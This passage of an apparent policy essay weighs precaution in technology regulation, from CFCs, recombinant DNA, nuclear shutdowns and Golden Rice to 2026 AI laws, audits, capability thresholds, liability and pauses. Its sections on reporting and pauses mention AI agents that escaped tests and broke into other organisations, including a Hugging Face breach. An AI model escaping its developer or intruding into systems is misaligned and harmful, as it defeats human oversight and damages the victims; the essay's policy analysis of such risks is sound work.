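People who favour precaution also cite chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a case where governments acted in time, but the European Environment Agency includes them among its "late lessons" because companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone limited them. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the rules came late in the technology's life but soon after the first warning.

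In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. In 1978 the United States banned them in most aerosol sprays, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar limits. The ban cost manufacturers little because they already had cheap substitutes for sprays. They kept using CFCs in refrigerators and to make foam.

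British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they agreed on why ozone was disappearing there. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause that month. The treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, once the evidence was stronger, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out.

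A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures come from models, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that action. But the models rest on chemistry that scientists have tested in laboratories and in the atmosphere, so they are more trustworthy than most claims about disasters that did not happen.

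### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genetic material combined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had fallen ill, and Berg's group had no power to enforce the pause, but researchers generally observed it.

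In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter safety measures for those judged more dangerous, and not to perform the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to a sealed facility.

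Scientists then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria and exposing mice to them in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, and by 1982 it had exempted most experiments. In the same year, American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

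The fear was probably unfounded for ordinary recombinant DNA experiments. Laboratories have since carried out enormous numbers of them under light rules, and no epidemic has followed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, came to regard the whole effort as a mistake. But the general pause lasted only about seven months, and the rules that followed let scientists collect the evidence that justified relaxing them, as the option-value argument recommends. Nobody seems to have estimated how much useful research the guidelines delayed, so it is hard to say how much harm the mistake did.

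### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Some of the strongest evidence that precaution can cause deaths comes from Japan, which closed all of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. It burned more imported fossil fuel instead, so electricity prices rose, much more in some regions than in others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compares these regions. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of Japan suffered at the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600.

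Neidell and his co-authors conclude that stopping nuclear production after the Fukushima accident contributed to more deaths than the accident did. That comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the benefit of closing reactors was a reduced chance of another accident, which the death toll at Fukushima does not measure.

The shutdown also left Japan short of electricity, and the government urged people to use less. He and Tanaka (2023) compared regions with different energy-saving targets and found that the campaigns significantly increased deaths, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used their air conditioning less. The news service Context reports their estimate of 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. This is far above the earlier figure, which concerned deaths from cold caused by higher prices. Both studies measure the effects of suddenly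 giving up an energy source the country depended on. A slower closure, with replacements ready, might have killed far fewer people.

Germany's decision to close its reactors is closer to regulating a harm before it occurs, since no German reactor had had such an accident. Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and the rest by 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine learning model on hourly data about German power plants to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution, which an earlier version of the paper estimated at about 1,100 a year.

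Germany's new wind and solar plants produced more than enough electricity to replace the closed reactors, as Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* points out. But if the reactors had stayed open, the wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was fairly obvious, because everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long term.

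The study also cannot directly measure what Germans gained. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, acknowledges that a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste are hard to value. A break-even calculation gives a rough check. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion (an assumed figure), the closures would be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if they removed a 0.6% to 1.6% annual chance of such an accident. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 14,000 reactor-years of operation, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14% chance a year. This supports the economists' conclusion that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger considerably, though two accidents are a small basis for a rate.

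Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attribute 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the exit. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, gives more than 20,000 deaths and 730 million tonnes in *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*. Both of WePlanet's figures are more than three times as high, which suggests that the two estimates differ mainly on how much coal the reactors would have replaced.

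### The delay of Golden Rice

The German and Japanese governments gave up something people already used, but people who lose out because of caution over a new product may never know what they missed. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

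*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not approving Golden Rice. It uses an earlier forecast that the rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, even on pessimistic assumptions. If farmers could have planted it from 2002, India lost about 2 million years of healthy life over ten years of delay, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3% a year.

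The economists then ask how large a danger the government must have perceived for the delay to make sense. They use the option-value reasoning of Arrow and Fisher. Let *N* be the net benefit of the rice apart from the perceived danger, *μ* the discount rate, *h* the yearly rate at which information arrives that settles whether the danger is real, and *q* the chance that it turns out not to be. A government should delay if it puts the irreversible cost above

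*N* × [*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*] / (*μ* + *h*).

With *N* at $2.76 billion, *μ* at about 3%, *h* at 10% and *q* at 50%, the threshold is $1.7 billion, the smallest feared harm that could justify the delay in this model. It is only 61% of the benefit because a government that waits may learn that its fear was unfounded and can still approve the rice. The figure doesn't measure damage or what Indian officials believed, but Wesseler and Zilberman see it as a sign of the influence of opponents such as Greenpeace.

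The estimated toll depends heavily on assuming that the rice was ready in 2002. The lines they describe contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and scientists announced the much richer version only in 2005. If farmers could have started growing it only in 2005, the undiscounted loss by 2012 would be 1.4 million healthy years instead of 2 million. Breeders also had trouble with yields, which were still lower than those of local varieties in Philippine trials around 2013. Regulators are not to blame for that part of the delay, although strict rules on field trials may have slowed the breeders too. In *Golden Rice*, a reply to their critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

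The health gains are also a forecast, since no country had grown the rice on a large scale. Even if the forecast were ten times too high, the loss would still be about 140,000 years of healthy life. Those who delay a promising technology need a comparably serious reason, but Wesseler and Zilberman cite extensive reviews that found no harm to human health from genetically modified crops.

### How common are false alarms?

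All the cases in the European Environment Agency's first volume were false negatives, meaning hazards wrongly treated as harmless. The agency says its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. It commissioned a review of such cases for the second volume.

That review grew out of Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They confirmed only four:

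- In 1971 American farmers planted too much maize for fear that a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, would return.
- In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 American regulators moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, by a mechanism that later proved irrelevant to humans.
- Several governments restricted the irradiation of food out of concern for consumers' health.

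According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, there was evidence of a real risk in about a third of the 88 cases, and in another third it was still unclear whether the risk was real. The rest included alarms that never led to a rule, and rules that reduced one risk but increased another.

The result depends on a strict definition, under which a case counted only if the authorities had taken preventive action and scientists now had high confidence that the risk was low. An article on the business site Cambridge Network objects that the authors judged this confidence subjectively, and that anything environmental groups still campaign about can hardly qualify. In *Regulatory False Positives*, published in the same journal as the review, Cox (2007) similarly argues that questionable criteria led the authors to label many highly uncertain risks as real.

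The objections could change the total. If every open case proved to be a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38% of the list. Even an undisputed count would not show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of precautionary rules. The review better supports the narrower point that critics often call a rule needless before anyone knows whether it was.

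This definition of a false positive also leaves out some of the most harmful mistakes. Nuclear accidents are a real risk, so Germany's exit from nuclear power would not count as a false positive, even if the extra coal smoke killed many more people than the reactors would have.

### Can these cases show whether early rules work?

Advocates choose most of the examples, and they tend to remember the warnings that came true. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, ten of them correct, and governments ignore them all. Fifty years later, people remember the ten disasters and the warnings that preceded them, but have forgotten the other 90 warnings. A history of the ten would be accurate, but nobody could tell from it whether the next warning has a 10% or a 90% chance of being right. If governments had acted on every warning instead, there would be no disasters to record, and the 90 needless rules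 might still be in force.

It is hard to show that a rule prevented harm unless scientists can reconstruct what would have happened without it. They can do this fairly well for the ozone layer. They could do it for recombinant DNA research because laboratories relaxed the precautions and nothing went wrong. They could count the damage from asbestos and lead because governments had let it happen.

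Forgone benefits are even harder to count. The nuclear studies could estimate them because there are records of electricity, prices and deaths, and the study of Europe's privacy law could estimate the number of missing apps because Google's store listed the existing ones. For Golden Rice, the estimate had to rely on a forecast. The evidence on late regulation has the same gap, since the Dutch asbestos estimate includes victims and clean-up costs but not what builders would have spent on other materials in 1965. Including those costs is unlikely to change the conclusion about asbestos.

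### Which of these technologies does AI resemble?

Four factors affected how well early rules worked: how fast the technology changed, how many people had to follow the rules, whether the technology could be withdrawn once it was in use, and how visible its harms were. The table covers the last three.

| | Who had to comply | Could anyone take it back? | How the harm appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asbestos** | Mines, factories and builders | Only by stripping it out of buildings | Cancer, decades later |
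| **Leaded petrol** | A few makers of the additive, and oil refineries | Sales could stop, but lead stayed in soil and bones | Slight damage to millions of children |
| **CFCs** | A small number of chemical companies | No; the main gases last for decades or longer | Instruments measured it |
| **Nuclear power** | Licensed operators | A reactor can close, but contamination lasts | Accidents were obvious |
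| **Golden Rice** | Breeders and farmers | Farmers could stop planting it, though genes may spread | No harm has appeared |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Laboratories, many with public funding | Yes, unless an organism escaped and spread | No harm has appeared |

Only a few companies can make the most capable AI models, as was true of CFCs, and this makes regulation easier. That may not last long if open-weight models keep catching up. CFC makers had to keep producing the gas to sell it, but a single published model file can supply every future user. In that respect, open-weight models are closer to asbestos, which a great many users came to possess.

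Some harms from AI are easier to see than others. If students or junior doctors slowly lose skills, the damage could be like that from leaded petrol, small for each person and visible only in surveys started early. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves records at once, though somebody still has to check them.

AI also changes much faster than these technologies did. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and the chemicals were still the same. A treaty on frontier models that took as long would apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

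Berg's pause is the closest precedent for the slowdown that some AI developers now support, because the people doing the work asked for it before anyone was hurt. But in 1974 hardly anyone was selling recombinant DNA products, and the NIH could later enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. AI companies have investors, customers and rivals, and no single funder they all depend on. The scientists at Asilomar also mainly wanted to prevent accidents, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether early rules could stop someone who wants to use AI to cause an epidemic.

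## Which rules can be justified before the harm occurs?

The rules a government can adopt before a harm occurs range from a duty to report accidents to a ban on training larger models. Because the government may be wrong about the danger, four questions matter for each rule: what is lost under it if the harm never comes, how much harm it prevents if the harm does come, whether it produces knowledge, and how easily the government can lift it. The table gives rough answers, which the details of a particular law can change.

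| Kind of rule | Cost if the harm never comes | Prevention if the harm comes | Knowledge | Ease of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting and transparency** | Low | Little by itself | Much, about events developers notice | Easy |
| **Outside audits** | Moderate | Some, if auditors can demand changes | Much, if auditors test the models | Fairly easy |
| **Staged release and sandboxes** | Moderate, from delayed benefits | Much, for harms that appear early | Much, but little about slow or hidden harms | Easy |
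| **Capability thresholds** | Mostly the cost of testing | Much, if the tests work and the duties are strict | Much | Fairly easy |
| **Liability with compulsory insurance** | Premiums | Much for ordinary accidents, little for catastrophes | Some, from insurers' inspections | Slow |
| **Spending on resilience** | Low, after counting its other benefits | Some, whatever the source of the harm | Little about AI | Easy |
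| **A general pause or ban** | High, and rising with its length | Much, if everyone complies | Little, unless researchers use the time | Easy in law if it has an end date, harder in politics |

The cheapest rules tend to prevent the least, so a government will usually need several.

### Reporting and transparency

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, every developer of frontier models will have to publish reports about its models and tell the state's Department of Financial Services about critical safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties and must help pay for a new oversight office. *New York Finalizes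 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make its own rules, so officials can change some details without waiting for the legislature.

New York's legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from earlier drafts of the bill and reduced the fines, which originally reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The resulting law is close to California's SB 53.

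The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €50 billion in sales, 3% is €1.5 billion, while SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be negligible.

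Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the summer's intrusions by AI agents as the act's first enforcement test. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and sent more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty cannot reveal incidents that the developer has missed, so outside tests and monitoring also matter.

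It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were in tests. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

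A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would close part of this gap. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of them require no injury or damage. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The breach of Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable under the bill, whereas SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. Including near misses in a reporting law adds little work for developers and provides much of the law's value.

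### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan or whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act uses both standards. According to the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, large developers would need an outside party to certify that they follow their plans, and only very large ones would need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plans are adequate. Checking only whether a company follows its plan is cheaper, but a company could pass with a plan that commits it to almost nothing.

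Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the proposed FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one test method into law. Methods for testing AI are still poor, so making today's methods law would be a mistake. But a verifier that depends on a few developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage bonds before 2008. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes how the government could revoke a verifier's licence and how Congress's own auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

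Officials could also do the testing themselves. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Government testing would remove the auditor's conflict of interest, but the department would have to compete with the high salaries AI companies pay to hire qualified staff.

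For now, America's national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore imposes little burden and is very easy to lift. This is an advantage when a government lifts a rule in response to reassuring evidence, but a defect here because the companies can abandon the accord in response to a competitor.

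The FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it, possibly without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version would have put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) under a federal standard. Trahan now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

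Industry groups object to the expense of differing state rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot show what auditing a few frontier developers would cost.

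### Staged release and sandboxes

Under a staged release, a small group uses a model before the public does. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The AI Act requires every EU country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where developers can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before releasing them.

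A short stage of limited access delays benefits by a few weeks and then ends automatically. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, accepts outside review but worries that it could slow companies so much that they fall behind people with malicious aims, according to The Straits Times. Her concern applies most to models that help defenders find security weaknesses, and a government can partly address it by including hospitals and power companies in the first stage.

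Staged release works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. A law could require developers to offer a model on their own servers for some months before publishing its weights. Large companies would find that easy. A university group that can afford to train a model may not be able to serve it to thousands of users, so the law would need to exempt models that show no dangerous abilities in testing.

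### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a measured level of ability at which stricter duties begin. It lets a government adopt a burdensome rule now but impose most of the burden only if the danger appears.

Suppose one model in five will have a dangerous ability, and that the chance of the $200 billion harm is 25% for those models and zero for the rest. The average chance is then 5%. Applying the $10 billion rule to every model costs $10 billion per model and prevents an expected $5 billion of harm, for an average loss of $5 billion. If a test identifies the dangerous models and the rule applies only to them, the average cost falls to $2 billion and the rule still prevents $5 billion of harm. The average gain is $3 billion per model, before the cost of testing. If the test misses half the dangerous models, the gain falls to $1.5 billion.

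Most laws use computing power instead, because a developer can measure it before training ends. The threshold is 10^25 calculations in the AI Act and ten times higher, 10^26, in the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Computing power is a crude guide to danger, which was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It works best for deciding which models developers must test, with the test results determining what happens next.

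Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, count the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold among its few precautionary elements. They argue that most European digital law protects fundamental rights and limits private power, rather than starting from scientific evidence about hazards as food and environmental law do.

The capability thresholds that existed in 2026 were mainly ones companies had set for themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reason for the exception is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful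 one take the lead. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and the new pledge doesn't bind Anthropic then. The company's decision later that year to delay its next model was therefore voluntary.

OpenAI followed its own risk threshold for its Astra model and still released it. Reuters reports in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began the release two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold led to tighter security and a narrower release, but OpenAI itself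 decided that these precautions were enough. A law could use the same threshold and give that decision to someone with no financial stake in the release.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Shavell's four considerations support different approaches to a catastrophe that may never come. Administrative cost favours liability, because courts and lawyers cost little until somebody is hurt, whereas a government has to pay regulators every year. Knowledge only partly favours liability, since a developer knows its model best but a government may know more about terrorists and weaknesses in the power grid. The developer's limited wealth and the difficulty of tracing an attack both favour rules in advance.

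A developer's inability to pay for all the harm it causes matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $200 million would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected $500 million of damage, so the developer should buy it. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, and the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $25 million. A developer that considers only its own money won't buy the safeguard.

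Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to what the developer can pay for harm, and the insurer can charge more careful companies less. But in this example, the developer and its insurers would have to be liable for $400 billion before the safeguard paid for itself, or $800 billion if victims could prove their case only half the time. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, which combines each operator's insurance with contributions from all the others, provides about $16 billion, while the Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion.

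Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no such records for a harm that has not yet occurred. If the law requires cover that no insurer will sell, it works as a ban. If the state promises to pay above some limit, developers can get cover, but taxpayers bear the largest losses.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts compensate for the developer's limited wealth by adding punitive damages when a smaller harm could have been much worse. In the example, the developer could not pay $950 billion of the $1 trillion. If 1,000 contained breaches occurred for every catastrophe, adding $950 million to the damages for each breach would make up the difference. However, a court would need to know how many breaches occur per catastrophe to set that sum, which amounts to knowing the disputed probability. There may also be no smaller breaches to punish in the case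 of a biological attack.

Liability is therefore a good main rule for chatbots that give bad medical advice, and a supplement for epidemics and attacks on infrastructure.

### Spending on resilience

Better security and disease monitoring have benefits whatever AI turns out to do. Suppose protecting hospitals' computers costs $2 billion and prevents $1.5 billion of damage from ordinary cybercrime. If an AI attack never comes, the programme's net cost is $0.5 billion. If the programme would also prevent 5% of the damage from a $200 billion AI attack, it breaks even when the probability of that attack is 5%. An analyst who left out ordinary cybercrime would calculate a break-even probability of 20%.

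But such a programme prevents only part of the harm, and the public pays for a danger that developers partly create. A levy on large developers, like the one that funds New York's new office, could shift some of the cost to them.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An *expiry clause* ends a rule unless the legislature renews it, which guards against the rule outlasting its reason. The June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act had one that would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years, along with its freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

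Three years may be too long for the freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia as saying of it, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If the danger grows quickly, the freeze could block a state's rules for most of the time they would have helped.

An expiry date forces a vote, but it can't make legislators look at the evidence. Congress repeatedly renewed some of the surveillance powers it adopted after the September 11 attacks, then let them lapse in 2020 because it could not agree on a new version. A scheduled review requires officials to consider whether a rule should change, but it doesn't force a decision. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but if the Commission does nothing, the lists stay as they are.

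Governments have recently loosened AI rules, mostly for reasons other than evidence about harm. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a milder one, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

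Whether a rule should expire by default depends on what would happen if the legislature let it lapse by mistake. An expiry date suits a reporting duty, because legislators can pass the duty again and will have lost some information. But if a restriction on publishing a dangerous model's weights lapses, the developer can publish them the next day, and no later law can bring them back. That restriction should end when there is specified evidence, such as tests that find the model gives no substantial help with pathogens. An independent body should have to examine that evidence on a fixed date so that the restriction doesn't continue through neglect.

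### Pauses and bans

Some bans give up very little of value. On 2 December 2026, for example, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The ban addresses a harm that already has many victims.

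A power to suspend one dangerous model imposes little burden until someone uses it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violators could face fines of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA, a site that summarises legislation. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power and require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also covers the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the option of moving to a backup or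 an earlier version. Neither power helps once a model's weights are public, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the risk be "imminent" is hard to meet when a harm may give no warning.

A general pause would stop all developers from training more capable models for a time. Its supporters can point out that the agents in the summer's incidents broke into other organisations during tests, before any rule about releases could apply. If a model might escape its developer, building and running it is the dangerous step. A pause would also ease the evidence dilemma by giving researchers time to finish studying existing models. Companies that want to slow down say they can't do it alone, and a pause that binds every developer would let them. If the pause has an end date, it delays the benefits of AI without giving them up.

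The best argument against a pause is that its drawbacks are certain, while its benefit depends on how people use the time. Some safety research needs the most capable models, so a pause could slow that work too. Chip makers would also keep making chips. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, the first model after a two-year pause could use four times as much as the last one before it, and developers would face all at once problems they might have noticed in two steps. Raising the limit on computing power gradually after the pause would reduce this danger but prolong the restriction.

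The hardest question is whether a government could enforce a pause. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which few companies could hide. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge a developer's intentions. But American export controls show that enforcement can still go wrong. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, for suspected chip smuggling, and the department did not act until November 2026 on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A pause would need better enforcement in every country with enough chips, and its limits would have to tighten as developers learned to train strong models with fewer of them.

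Partial compliance with a pause could be worse than no pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if everyone continues, 1% if everyone pauses, and 3% if careful developers pause while a careless one takes the lead (these figures are invented). The pause then reduces the risk only if the chance of full compliance is above 50%. A country that pauses alone will fall behind if the pause lasts longer than its lead. If its nearest careless rival is four months behind, a six-month pause leaves the rival two months ahead.

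People who estimate these figures differently will disagree about a pause, but governments can influence the chance of full compliance. They could start now by registering large stocks of chips, agreeing on inspections and requiring developers to show that they can stop a training run. These steps would cost far less than a pause, and without them a government that later found strong evidence of danger could not reliably impose a pause.
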